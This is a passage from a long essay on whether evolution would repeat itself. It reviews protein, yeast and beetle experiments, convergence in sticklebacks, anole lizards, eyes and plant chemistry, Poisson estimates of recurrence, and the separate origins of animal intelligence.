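In 2018 Starr, Thornton and colleagues studied how Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, evolved along the billion-year lineage leading to modern baker's yeast. About half of the 98 amino acid changes on that lineage reduced fitness when the researchers put them into the ancestral protein one at a time. Most of the old amino acids reduced fitness when put into the modern protein. More than 75 per cent of the changes had depended on earlier mutations, been entrenched by later ones that made the old amino acid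 harmful, or both.

In a 2021 study, Thornton's group and Bryan Dickinson's laboratory combined resurrection with repeated evolution. Victoria Xie and colleagues started from several ancestors of the BCL-2 family, proteins that help control cell death, and selected them for the same binding preferences. Replicates from the same ancestor differed partly by chance. Replicates from distantly related ancestors acquired virtually no mutations in common, despite strong and identical selection.

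In 2022, Yeonwoo Park, Brian Metzger and Thornton measured how quickly such differences build up. They tested every possible single amino acid change in a series of ancestral and modern steroid receptors spanning 700 million years. Over that time, the effects of most mutations stopped correlating with their original effects. Most effects changed gradually and at a roughly constant rate, because of many weak interactions. Biologists can therefore estimate how long predictions about a typical mutation's effect will hold, even if they cannot predict the direction in which any one mutation's effect will change. The 2023 review *Epistasis and evolution* also discusses this study.

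Other proteins may be more predictable. *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis in an α-helix of β-lactamase TEM-1* (2026) reports experiments that measured interactions between mutations in an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin. Some of these interactions also left traces in the sequences of distantly related enzymes, so they must have lasted a long time. In *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution*, Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues (2026) give epistasis a smaller role in entrenchment than the Hsp90 results suggest, at least for changes that do not affect fitness.

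One form of epistasis makes fitness more predictable. A beneficial mutation usually helps a fit organism less than an unfit one, so populations that acquire different mutations tend to gain fitness at similar, slowing rates. Nobody yet knows whether this pattern still helps with prediction over hundreds of millions of years.

All of this work concerns which amino acids proteins contain. The steroid receptors kept binding DNA and responding to hormones while the effects of mutations drifted. The decline in predictability that Thornton's group measured is therefore good evidence that a replay of evolution would produce different protein sequences, but weak evidence about whether it would produce hormones, let alone brains.

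### Two distant yeasts in the same conditions

If accumulated history matters, distantly related species should adapt to the same environment in different ways. N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*. Budding yeast, which bakers use, and fission yeast share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes, but their lineages separated so long ago that the genes are no longer in the same order. In an earlier experiment, budding yeast had evolved for 10,000 generations in a sugary, unshaken medium. N'Guessan's group started 15 populations of fission yeast in the same medium. They lost five to contamination or handling errors and kept the other ten going for 10,000 generations.

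All ten fission yeast populations became fitter than their ancestor. They gained less than budding yeast did, even though they started out less fit and so might seem to have had more room to improve. The researchers suspect that fission yeast had fewer ways to adapt because it ferments poorly without oxygen.

In fission yeast, 19 genes acquired mutations that spread through at least two of the ten populations, more than chance would explain. The earlier experiment found 189 such genes in budding yeast, each in at least six populations. It had many more populations and used a different threshold, so the totals do not show that evolution was more repeatable in budding yeast. Comparing what the genes do is more informative. In budding yeast, most were involved in making adenine (a component of DNA), in mating or in a signalling pathway that controls growth. In fission yeast, most were involved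 in coping with low oxygen or the chemical damage that can follow.

The most common change in fission yeast was a shift in how cells process carbon, which made them less dependent on oxygen. Much of this adaptation appeared in gene activity rather than in mutations to the same genes. Wild fission yeasts and some of their close relatives have evolved similar changes, so the experiment reproduced something that happens in nature, but only among related species. Across the two yeasts, higher fitness evolved repeatedly, but the means of achieving it mostly differed.

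### Seed beetles in heat and cold

Animal populations usually start with a great deal of inherited variation, so they can evolve the same traits sooner than microbes grown from a single cell, which must wait for new mutations. Fruit flies from three latitudes, for example, evolved the same body size, fecundity and resistance to starvation within 22 generations in a laboratory.

In *Repeatability of evolution and genomic predictions of temperature adaptation in seed beetles*, Rêgo, Baur and colleagues (2025) studied beetles from California, Brazil and Yemen that had lived in the laboratory at 29 °C for about 200 generations. They moved two lines from each place to 35 °C and two to 23 °C. Because insects cope less well with temperatures a few degrees too high than a few degrees too low, the researchers expected selection to be stronger, and evolution more repeatable, at 35 °C.

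The researchers represented each line's evolutionary change in seven traits, such as adult weight and number of offspring, as an arrow in a seven-dimensional space and measured the angles between the arrows. An angle of 0° means that two lines changed in the same direction, and 90° means that their changes were unrelated. The average angle was 39° between hot lines and 67° between cold lines, so the traits did evolve more repeatably in the heat. The hot lines also changed faster per generation.

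The genes showed the reverse pattern, with all six cold lines sharing 296 genes in which selection had apparently acted and all six hot lines sharing only 51. Chance would have produced about two shared genes in the cold and fewer than one in the heat. On average, a pair of cold lines shared 33 per cent of their candidate genes, compared with 21 per cent for a pair of hot lines. For individual DNA letters, the average angles were 83° and 85°, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Even these faint similarities came mostly from lines with the same ancestry.

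As a result, the researchers could use DNA to predict how well hot lines had adapted only when they had learned the pattern from beetles of the same origin. Rêgo and colleagues think that many combinations of genes can produce heat tolerance and that epistasis matters more in the heat. Strong selection thus made the traits more repeatable, but not the genetic changes. Intelligence is also a trait, so this slightly supports the idea that it would recur, though the beetles were all of one species.

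### Limits of time, setting and starting point

One of the twelve populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate, which suggests a chance of about 8 per cent for a population in those conditions. With so few populations, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.2 and 38 per cent.

An outcome that never appears is even harder to interpret. Suppose none of the twelve populations evolves some trait in 70,000 generations. Together they have lived through 840,000 generations, so by the same reasoning as for the ancestral bacteria, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 840,000, or once in 280,000 generations. At 2,400 generations a year, a single population would then take about 117 years on average to evolve the trait. If the rate stayed constant, the trait would almost certainly evolve within a few thousand years, even though it had not appeared in decades of laboratory work.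 Intelligence on Earth arose after billions of years of evolution, so an experiment's failure to produce such a step could not show that it is improbable in nature. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* makes a similar point about the origin of mitochondria, which would probably take thousands or millions of years of artificial evolution to repeat.

Laboratory environments are also much simpler than natural ones. Lenski's bacteria live on one main food at a constant temperature, with no predators or rival species. Such experiments show how far chance mutations can make identical populations diverge, but they exclude the asteroids and mass extinctions on which much of Gould's argument rested. They also exclude most of the ways in which species shape one another's evolution. When Justin Meyer and colleagues added a virus to *E. coli*, the virus evolved the ability to enter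 the cells through a different surface protein, but only after the bacteria had evolved certain mutations of their own.

Every experiment also begins with organisms that have already taken most of the difficult steps. William Ratcliff and colleagues showed in 2012 that baker's yeast can evolve clusters of many cells within about two months if the experimenter keeps only the cells that sink fastest. This is a striking early step towards large organisms, but the yeast already had complex cells with nuclei and mitochondria, which are known to have evolved only once, and ancestors of yeast had been multicellular. The experiment indicates how likely clusters are to evolve from a late starting point, but not how often life that began with simple cells would get that far.

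The surveys and the yeast experiment suggest that outcomes repeat less as the starting organisms become less alike. Most replays use a single strain or closely related ones, so their results are probably more similar than they would be if the starting organisms were very different. Experimenters can widen the range a little by choosing more distantly related species. But to study groups that have been separate for hundreds of millions of years, or traits as large as eyes or wings, biologists have to rely on cases that have already evolved in nature.

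## Independent origins in nature and what counting them shows

Eyes, wings and many other traits have evolved more than once, often in lineages that separated hundreds of millions of years ago. If each origin counts as a successful independent trial, a trait with many origins should be likely to evolve again. The strength of this inference depends on how independent the origins were, and on how many lineages could have evolved the trait but did not.

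### Finding origins on a family tree

To count origins, biologists draw a family tree, usually from DNA, mark which living species have the trait, and infer which ancestors had it. Suppose species A and B are each other's closest relatives, as are C and D, and only A and C have eyes. Eyes may have evolved twice, once in A's line and once in C's. Or they may have evolved once, before the four species separated, and B and D later lost them. The first history needs two changes and the second needs three. The simplest rule is to prefer the history with the fewest changes, which here gives two origins.

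The rule can mislead because organs are often easier to lose than to gain. With invented numbers, let a lineage without eyes have a 1 per cent chance of gaining them along each branch of the tree, and a lineage with eyes a 30 per cent chance of losing them. The tree has seven branches: one leading to the common ancestor of all four species, one to the ancestor of each pair and one to each species. The probabilities of the two histories are

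one gain and two losses: 0.01 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3² ≈ 0.00022

two gains: 0.01² × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.0001

A single origin is now about twice as probable as two. *A Single Origin for Nymphalid Butterfly Eyespots* applied this kind of reasoning to the ringed marks on many butterflies' wings. It let gains and losses happen at different rates, compared the likelihoods of one, two and three origins, and concluded that there had been only one.

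Berger, Stoilova and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive molecular convergence is pervasive across deep time*, counted nine origins of eyes among jellyfish and their relatives, a group more than 650 million years old. Under their broad definition of an eye as a patch of light-sensitive cells next to pigment cells, nine is a minimum, because they counted origins as one when only an uncertain branch of the tree separated them, and because their tree included only living species and so missed any eyes that evolved in lineages that later died out.

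### When relatives share the genes

Threespine sticklebacks are small fish that live in the sea and in fresh water. According to *A recurrent regulatory change underlying altered expression and Wnt response*, marine sticklebacks typically have 32 or more bony plates along their sides, and freshwater ones have seven or fewer. Marine sticklebacks colonised newly formed lakes and streams across the northern hemisphere at the end of the last ice age, about 15,000 years ago, and repeatedly lost most of these plates.

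These populations are not independent trials, because many of the lake populations inherited the low-plated gene version from a common stock. Colosimo, Peichel and colleagues (2004), in *The Genetic Architecture of Parallel Armor Plate Reduction in Threespine Sticklebacks*, found that the same stretch of DNA had a major effect on plate reduction in two widely separated populations. *Adaptation via pleiotropy and linkage* explains that the freshwater versions of such genes persist in the sea because fish that move between the two habitats keep carrying them back. The lake populations are therefore good evidence that fresh water repeatedly favours light armour, but much weaker evidence about how easily light armour evolves in a species that lacks the gene version for it.

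Some of the same fish have also lost their pelvic spines, this time through separate mutations. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* describes a survey of 13 populations with a reduced pelvis. Nine had their own deletion, each with different end points, and all nine deletions removed or damaged the same 488-letter stretch of DNA, which turns on the gene *Pitx1* in the developing pelvis. The other four had no deletion there. *Fragile DNA contributes to repeated evolution* attributes the nine deletions to this stretch of DNA breaking unusually easily. The deletions are independent origins, but they all depended on a fragile stretch of DNA that the fish inherited from their common ancestor.

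A very small inherited difference can also prevent a repeat. In mosquitoes, changing one amino acid in a nerve enzyme gives strong resistance to organophosphate insecticides. Researchers found this change in five species and not in 12 others. In the five species, the DNA code for the original amino acid was GGC, and changing one letter gives AGC, which codes for the resistant form. The others had GGA or GGG, so they needed two changes. All three codes produce the same protein, so the difference didn't affect the enzyme, but it mattered for resistance once people began to spray.

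Close relatives usually share such details, so their convergence is weaker evidence about a replay that starts further back. A trait that evolves in both an insect and a mammal does not depend on anything peculiar to insects or to mammals. But the degree of kinship is only a rough guide. In a study of fishes in toxic springs, Tobler and colleagues compared gene activity in ten populations and counted the genes that had shifted convergently in each of the 45 possible pairs. The number ranged from 0 to 412, out of 11,390 genes. Kinship made no difference, and they think this is because hydrogen sulfide attacks energy-producing machinery that nearly all animals share, and because the fish already had an ancient pathway for detoxifying it. Populations whose ancestors separated up to 40 million years ago thus began with much the same biochemistry. Some of the detoxification genes were among those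 that shifted most often, and the most widely shared shift occurred in 38 of the 45 pairs.

Three of the species live in the same spring. Their gene activity changed in similar ways, but the researchers found hardly any convergence in their DNA. As in the laboratory experiments, outcomes repeated less at finer levels of description.

### Lizards on four islands

*Anolis* lizards, or anoles, come closer than most natural cases to a replicated experiment, because biologists know which islands they colonised and can see where a form failed to evolve. Anoles reached Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico about 50 million years ago. On each island, different species specialised in different parts of the vegetation. Biologists recognise six types, called ecomorphs, named after their usual perches: trunk-ground, trunk, trunk-crown, crown-giant, twig and grass-bush.

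Mahler, Ingram and colleagues (2013), in *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations*, tested whether lizards on different islands resemble one another more than chance would explain. As National Geographic reported, Luke Mahler measured 100 of the 119 species on these islands, recording their size, proportions and number of toe pads. For each species, the team found the most similar species on any other island. The real lizards were much closer to their counterparts than lizards in repeated simulations of random evolution were to theirs. The team also estimated which combinations of traits selection had favoured in each lineage, and found that unrelated lineages had arrived at the same combination far more often than in the simulations.

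The repetition was incomplete. Jonathan Losos, one of Mahler's co-authors, pointed out in Anole Annals' *Replaying The Tape Of Life* (2013) that Jamaica has no grass-bush anoles and that neither Jamaica nor Puerto Rico has trunk anoles. With six types and four islands, that leaves 21 of 24 possible combinations of type and island, or 88 per cent. But biologists put those six types on the list because they recur. Cuba also has heavy, slow lizards that crush snails and look like chameleons, and Hispaniola has a species that lives in leaf litter. Neither type has a counterpart elsewhere. Including them gives 23 out of 32, or 72 per cent, and counting other one-off types would lower the figure further. Mahler and colleagues found that the area available to a lineage affects how readily it reaches new combinations of traits, which may be why Cuba and Hispaniola, the two largest islands, have such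 unusual forms.

A closer look at the anatomy reveals more differences. Feiner, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Plasticity and evolutionary convergence in the locomotor skeleton*, measured 132 features of the limbs, shoulders and hips in 95 species. As in the seed beetle study, they compared directions by angle. They represented the difference between two ecomorphs on one island as an arrow and measured its angle to the corresponding arrow on another island, with 0° meaning the same direction and 90° no relation. The angle averaged 54° over 53 comparisons. It was indistinguishable from 90° in only one comparison and from 0° in only five.

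The outcome also depends on the setting. Poe and Anderson (2019), in *The existence and evolution of morphotypes in Anolis lizards*, sorted 336 species from the islands and the American mainland into types by their measurements. They found that particular types tended to occur either on islands or on the mainland, so forecasts for Central America based only on the island lizards would have been poor.

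Losos recalls that Gould once told a reporter he had not meant his tape metaphor to apply to evolution on so small a scale. Mahler replied that Gould had applied the argument to mammals and predatory birds from the era when anoles were diversifying. Both points matter less because every trial began with an anole. The islands therefore show what would probably happen if anoles colonised similar islands again, but not whether lizards would evolve again.

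### Eyes

Eyes are the usual example of convergence between distant lineages. In 1977 Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr estimated that light-sensing organs had evolved independently at least 40 times, and many authors still quote that figure. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* summarises work by the palaeobiologist George McGhee, who counts at least 49 lineages. His total includes any organ with a cluster of light-sensitive cells, and covers six types, from flat eyespots through pits and cups to compound eyes, which have many lenses, and camera eyes, which have one. Each type has evolved at least five times. The number relevant to whether sharp vision would evolve again is therefore much smaller than 49.

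Vertebrates, octopuses, insects and jellyfish build their eyes with related regulatory genes, which switch other genes on and off. Their common ancestor probably had light-sensitive cells and many of these genes, but no complex eye. Biologists call this pattern deep homology, and many infer that the inherited parts made later eyes easier to evolve. If they are right, the 49 origins are evidence that eyes were likely to evolve among that ancestor's descendants, but much weaker evidence about life that began separately.

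Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, offer a different explanation. They simulated groups of 20 lineages, each evolving a new body part by changing the activity of 50 regulatory genes. When selection acts on only a few features of the part, many patterns of gene activity will produce them. For example, if the activities x and y of two genes must only satisfy x + y = 2, there are infinitely many solutions, but also requiring x − y = 0 leaves only x = y = 1. In the simulations, lineages that began with very different gene activity stayed different when selection acted on few features and became alike when it acted on many. Distantly related animals may therefore use similar genes to make eyes because few combinations work, even if their common ancestor had no forerunner of an eye.

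The effect was weaker when Jiang and colleagues also let the influence of each gene evolve. They gave every lineage the same regulatory genes and the same target, so their model is evidence about how a complex organ would evolve a second time, but not about whether it would.

Berger and colleagues compared protein sequences from 9,194 gene families in 86 species of jellyfish and their relatives. Even species that diverged more than 600 million years ago had often acquired identical changes under selection. But pairs of species that had both evolved eyes shared no more of these changes overall than other pairs, and genes linked to eyes had often changed convergently in species without eyes. The same protein change in two animals with eyes may therefore have nothing to do with vision. These results do not contradict the explanation by Jiang and colleagues, who modelled gene activity rather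 than proteins, but they leave it without direct support.

### Photosynthesis, caffeine and taxol

Plants supply some of the highest counts. The enzyme that captures carbon dioxide in photosynthesis sometimes captures oxygen by mistake, especially in hot weather. Some plants, called C4 plants, avoid this by concentrating carbon dioxide around the enzyme. Others, called CAM plants, take in carbon dioxide at night, when they lose less water. Both methods require changes to the chemistry and anatomy of the leaf. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (Scossa, Bulut and colleagues, 2026) gives at least 61 origins for C4 and at least 66 for CAM.

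Complex traits can therefore recur. Ordinary plants already use most of the enzymes that C4 and CAM photosynthesis require for other purposes, so each origin mostly involved rearranging existing parts. The origins are also unevenly distributed. In 2012 the Grass Phylogeny Working Group found 22 to 24 C4 origins in one of the two main branches of the grass family and none in the other, which has about as many species.

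Distantly related lineages can evolve the same chemical defence. Coffee, tea, citrus and yerba mate all make caffeine, though their ancestors separated more than 100 million years ago. They use enzymes from the same gene family, but not the same intermediate steps. Catnip and pea aphids both make nepetalactone, which repels insects and which female aphids also use to attract males. The plant and insect lineages separated about 1.6 billion years ago and use unrelated genes, yet they make it through the same sequence of intermediate compounds. Inherited genes cannot explain this resemblance between catnip and aphids, which probably reflects similar enemies and the limited number of chemical routes to the product.

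Other compounds have not recurred in this way. Scossa and colleagues cite two cancer drugs, paclitaxel (Taxol) from yew trees and vinblastine from the Madagascar periwinkle, that are each made by only a narrow group of plants. They suggest that long, complicated chemical pathways limit convergence, whereas short pathways that begin close to the cell's basic chemistry, like caffeine's, favour it. They also warn that most studies credit natural selection almost automatically, though inherited constraints and chance may have contributed just as much.

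### From a count to a chance of recurrence

A simple calculation shows how much a count could reveal under ideal conditions. It is only an illustration. Suppose that origins of a trait occur at random and independently of one another, and that a rerun would offer the same opportunity, with as many suitable lineages for as long a time. The number of origins then follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly n origins is

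P(n) = e^(−λ) × λⁿ / n!

and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ).

We do not know λ, but the observed count limits it. For five origins, the 95 per cent interval for λ runs from about 1.6 to 11.7. At the lower end, there would be five or more origins only 2.5 per cent of the time, and at the upper end, there would be five or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. Even at the lower end, the chance of recurrence is 1 − e^(−1.6), or about 80 per cent. For a single origin, the interval runs from about 0.03, the λ that solves 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, to about 5.6. The chance of recurrence could be anything from 2.5 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

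| Origins observed | 95% interval for the expected number | Chance of at least one in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 2.5% to over 99% |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 21% to over 99% |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 | 46% to over 99% |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 80% to over 99% |

A second or third origin therefore adds a lot of information, but a fortieth adds almost none. A forecaster who is confident that a trait evolved independently at least five times need not worry much about whether there was a sixth origin.

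The assumptions fail in several ways, and the resulting errors are not all in the same direction. Reruns may not offer the same opportunity. If a planet stayed habitable for half as long, and origins were equally likely at any time, λ would halve. The chance calculated from the lower end for five origins would then fall from 80 per cent to about 56.

Origins also cluster, as they do in grasses. Suppose all five origins of a trait lie in one branch of the tree, and that branch had only an even chance of arising. Then the chance of recurrence is at most about 50 per cent, however many times the trait evolved within the branch, unless other branches could also produce it. The Poisson interval does not include this risk, which matters mainly for a replay that begins before the branch arose.

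Origins are also not independent of each other. When the first species to adopt a way of life shuts out later ones, the count makes recurrence look less likely than it is. One origin can also encourage others, as when predators evolve better sight and their prey come under pressure to see them coming. A count of one is even harder to interpret when our own existence required the trait, because we would not exist to observe a count of zero.

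### What the counts leave out

Biologists notice when two lineages evolve the same trait but rarely record when a lineage does not. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* points out that biologists usually pick out striking cases of convergence and then look for an environmental feature that would explain them. White animals in snowy places appear to be camouflaged, but the snow flea, a tiny relative of insects that walks on the snow, is almost black, perhaps because it needs the sun's warmth more than it needs to hide.

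The same bias affects genetics. Researchers have linked a gene to an evolved difference in about 1,000 catalogued cases, and 111 genes account for more than half of them. This suggests that evolution often reuses the same genes, but researchers studying a new species tend to test the genes that mattered in earlier ones, and the catalogue omits the tests that failed.

Not knowing how many lineages failed to evolve a trait matters more for some forecasts than for others. The total number of origins is enough to estimate whether a trait would return somewhere in a full rerun of Earth's history, but estimating whether it would evolve in a particular group, or on an island, also requires knowing how many similar groups had the chance. Five origins among ten lineages would suggest a much higher chance than five among ten thousand. Even a long list of convergent traits does not show what share of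 all traits are convergent.

Some failures of convergence are well known. The marsupials of Australia include counterparts of wolves, anteaters and flying squirrels, 13 types by one count, but none has evolved powered flight, as bats did among the placental mammals. A newborn marsupial must use its front legs to crawl to its mother's teat, and some biologists suspect that this has prevented those legs from becoming wings. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass through the retina. Octopus eyes have no blind spot because the fibres run behind the cells. No vertebrate has evolved this arrangement in some 500 million years, although our brains have evolved ways to fill in the gap.

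Another objection is that broad descriptions inflate the numbers. Mariscal (2014), in *Universal Biology*, cites McGhee's finding that live birth has evolved in nearly 50 lineages. That figure is impressive as evidence that some animals would bear live young, but it combines sharks, snakes and mammals, which nourish their young in quite different ways. It is a mistake to use a broad count to predict something specific, for example by citing 49 kinds of light-sensing organ as evidence that camera eyes like ours would evolve again.

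Mariscal also discusses the more basic objection that all known life shares one ancestry. Before Louis Pasteur and Charles Darwin, many naturalists thought that living things arose repeatedly from non-living matter. If that were true, a feature common to all species would have arisen independently millions of times, and one could reasonably expect it on other planets. Because all life is related, such a feature may have appeared only once. Even the plant and the aphid that make the same compound inherited the same genetic code and amino acids, and much of their basic metabolism.

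How serious this is again depends on where the replay starts. Convergence among the descendants of the Burgess animals is the right evidence for a replay that starts in the Burgess seas. But if the replay starts at the origin of life, or on another planet, all the independent origins counted in nature come from a single trial.

### A limited number of workable designs

McGhee and Conway Morris reply that convergence has a cause independent of ancestry. Water, light and gravity behave the same way everywhere, and only a few designs work well. A large animal that swims fast has to reduce drag, and dolphins, sharks and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs all have streamlined bodies. McGhee predicts that any large, fast swimmers under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa will have the same shape. Conway Morris similarly expects trees elsewhere to be green, because he thinks no molecule does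 chlorophyll's job better.

Some evidence for this reply comes from outside the list of convergences, so it avoids the charge of cherry-picking. Many aquatic animals swim by rippling a long fin. In both vertebrates and invertebrates, the length of each ripple is consistently about 20 times its average amplitude. Researchers tried other ratios in computer simulations and with robotic fins, and found that 20 gave the greatest speed and force. These tests showed how the alternatives would have performed, which a count of origins cannot do. The laws of optics likewise seem to allow only a few ways to build an eye that forms a sharp image.

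Highly varied parts can also produce a small number of designs. There are 2³⁰, or more than a billion, possible RNA strands 30 letters long that use only A and U, but one computer analysis found that they fold into only about 1,000 shapes. Nobody could predict which strand would evolve, but a prediction of its shape would be much more likely to be right.

It is hard to know whether the list of workable designs is complete. Pit vipers sense heat through two small pits in the face, and calculations from optics suggested that the resulting picture should be very blurred. In experiments, however, the snakes could aim at a warm target to within five degrees, and a later model showed how a simple network of nerve cells could sharpen the image. When the computer scientist Karl Sims let virtual creatures evolve in simulated water and on simulated land, they developed a limited number of ways to move,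 which supports McGhee, but a few of those ways are unknown in real animals. In nature, some microbes get energy from light with a purple pigment unrelated to chlorophyll.

The reply also does not establish the conclusion that Conway Morris draws from it. Physics can explain why fast swimmers resemble one another, but McGhee's forecast for Europa applies only if fast swimmers exist there. The limits on design make convergence much more likely among lineages that take up the same way of life. To estimate how often a lineage will take it up, a biologist still has to count origins and any recorded failures.

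## Has intelligence evolved more than once?

The answer depends on what intelligence means, and the word has no standard definition. People who ask whether it would evolve again may mean any of three things. The first is flexible problem-solving, the ability to deal with many kinds of new problem instead of relying on fixed responses. The second is human-like language together with cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps what earlier ones learned and adds to it. The third is a technological civilisation, which is what scientists who look for signals from other planets usually mean. The astronomer Carl Sagan defined this as any creatures able to build and operate radio telescopes, a convenient definition because our own telescopes might detect signals from theirs.

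Building a radio telescope requires cumulative culture, which seems to require flexible problem-solving. Fewer lineages therefore count as intelligent when intelligence is defined more narrowly.

| Outcome | Lineages that have it | Known independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible problem-solving | Monkeys and apes, whales, elephants, crows, parrots, octopuses and their relatives | At least 6 |
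| Language and open-ended cumulative culture | Humans, and perhaps some extinct relatives | 1 |
| Technological civilisation | Humans | 1 |

### Problem-solving in birds, mammals and octopuses

New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs and leaves and use them to pull insects out of holes. In 2018 Auguste von Bayern and colleagues gave eight of these crows rods that were too short to reach food but could fit together. Four of the birds joined two rods without any demonstration, and one went on to make tools from three and four pieces. Rooks do not use tools in the wild, but when Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery showed four of them a worm floating out of reach in a tube of water, all four dropped in stones until the worm rose to the top.

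Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight young ravens a set of tests that psychologists had used to compare apes with children. By four months old, the ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on most of the tests, though not on the spatial ones.

It is harder to tell how the animals solve such problems. A rook might understand that stones displace water, or it might just repeat whatever brings the worm closer. In *Children of time*, a review of the evidence on intelligent animals, Mussini (2023) describes the support for causal reasoning in crows as tentative.

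Parrots have comparable abilities. Goffin's cockatoos, from Indonesia, make different tools to wedge open, pierce and scoop out a hard fruit, and use them in sequence. Keas, from New Zealand, have used sticks to set off baited traps.

Among non-primate mammals, whales (including dolphins) and elephants stand out for their intelligence. Some bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, wear sponges on their snouts while they search the sea floor for fish, a habit that daughters learn from their mothers. Preston Foerder and colleagues hung fruit out of reach of a young Asian elephant called Kandula. He ignored the sticks they provided, but fetched a large plastic cube and stood on it to reach the fruit.

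Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are cephalopods, a group of molluscs. Alexandra Schnell and colleagues found in 2021 that cuttlefish would leave a piece of prawn alone for up to about two minutes to get live shrimp, which they prefer. Julian Finn and colleagues filmed octopuses off Indonesia carrying coconut shell halves across the sea floor and later hiding inside them.

Behaviour leaves few fossils, so palaeontologists rely mainly on brain size to judge whether the common ancestors of these animals had similar abilities. The usual measure is the encephalisation quotient,

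EQ = actual brain mass / brain mass expected for an animal of that size.

The average living mammal has an EQ of 1. A standard formula predicts a brain mass of about 194 grams for a 65-kilogram person, so a brain of 1,350 grams has an EQ of about 7. The measure is crude, since gorillas have lower EQs than capuchin monkeys, but large differences are informative. Mussini reports an EQ of about 0.5 for the common ancestor of whales and hippos, compared with 4 to 5 for dolphins. An early relative of elephants that lived about 35 million years ago had an EQ of about 0.2, roughly a tenth that of living elephants.

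Crows and parrots reached encephalization quotients (EQs) similar to those of apes by different routes. As crows evolved, their brains grew faster than their bodies, whereas parrots mostly evolved smaller bodies. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates probably had no brain.

This gives at least six origins. The count could be higher, because brain size also increased separately in the monkeys of South America and those of Africa and Asia, and probably several times within each group. Six origins would normally make a trait likely to evolve again in a rerun. But five of the six are in vertebrates, so for a rerun that starts before vertebrates existed, two is the safer count. By the same calculation as for other traits, two origins are compatible with a chance of recurrence as low as about 21 per cent.

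### How birds and mammals build their brains

Mammals do much of their reasoning in the neocortex, a sheet of six layers of nerve cells. Birds have clusters of nerve cells instead, so for much of the twentieth century anatomists thought that bird behaviour must be mostly reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that circuits in the dorsal ventricular ridge, part of the bird forebrain, resemble those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from their common ancestor, a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Luis Puelles later found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

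Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes three studies, published in *Science* in February 2025, that drew on both kinds of evidence. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, tracked when and where nerve cells form in the embryos of chickens, geckos and mice. The mature circuits were very similar, but their cells had formed at different times and in different orders and regions. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compared this to the wings of birds and bats.

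In another of the studies, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues found that birds and mammals build similar circuits from different types of cell. The third, led by Nikolai Hecker and Niklas Kempynck, found that chickens, mice and humans nevertheless share some of the DNA that influences how these regions develop. Birds and mammals have also kept similar inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other neurons.

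Researchers still disagree about how much the shared parts matter. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün, a former member of Karten's laboratory, thought the results were closer to Karten's view. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* stresses that the forebrain's cell populations are deeply conserved across vertebrates despite anatomical differences.

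The three studies are good evidence that similar circuits can evolve by different routes, but they are only indirect evidence about intelligence. Chickens and geckos have these circuits too, so the circuits cannot be the reason crows are cleverer than chickens. Brain growth in particular lineages is better evidence that intelligence evolved separately, and it would still be evidence even if Karten were right about the circuits.

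The studies are more useful for working out what a replay of evolution would need. If birds can reason without a six-layered neocortex, the chance of intelligence recurring does not depend on how likely a neocortex is to evolve. The number and packing of nerve cells may matter more than their layout. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found in 2016 that a macaw has more nerve cells in its forebrain than a macaque monkey, although its whole brain is much smaller. Octopuses have a different design, with more than half of their roughly 500 million nerve cells in their arms.

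### Language and cumulative culture

Many animals learn from one another. In 1999 Andrew Whiten and colleagues listed 39 habits, including ways of using tools and grooming, that are common in some chimpanzee communities and absent from others for no obvious ecological reason. In 1980 observers saw a humpback whale off New England slap the water with its tail before feeding. By 2007 nearly 40 per cent of the local whales had adopted the method, mostly by learning it from companions.

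Cumulative culture requires more, because each generation has to improve on what it learned. Lewis Dean and colleagues tested for this by giving groups of young children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each harder than the last and with a better reward. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached the final stage within two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees got there in 30 hours, and no capuchin did in 53. The children taught and copied one another much more than the other animals did.

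Other species have some of the ingredients of cumulative culture. New Caledonian crows cut tools from leaves in three designs, and Gavin Hunt and Russell Gray argued in 2003 that the more complex designs developed from a simpler one. Mussini accepts this as a hint of cumulative culture, but not of the open-ended kind that people have. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues showed that bumblebees can learn from a trained bee to solve a two-step puzzle, which no bee had solved alone in up to 24 days. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported a similar result for chimpanzees that year. If cumulative culture required only the ability to learn things an animal could not have invented itself, it would have evolved several times.

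Language has a similar pattern. The ability to copy sounds evolved in parrots, songbirds and whales separately from humans, and bonobos combine a few of their calls in meaningful ways. But only humans, among living animals, are known to combine signals by rules into an unlimited range of new messages.

### One species in 50 billion

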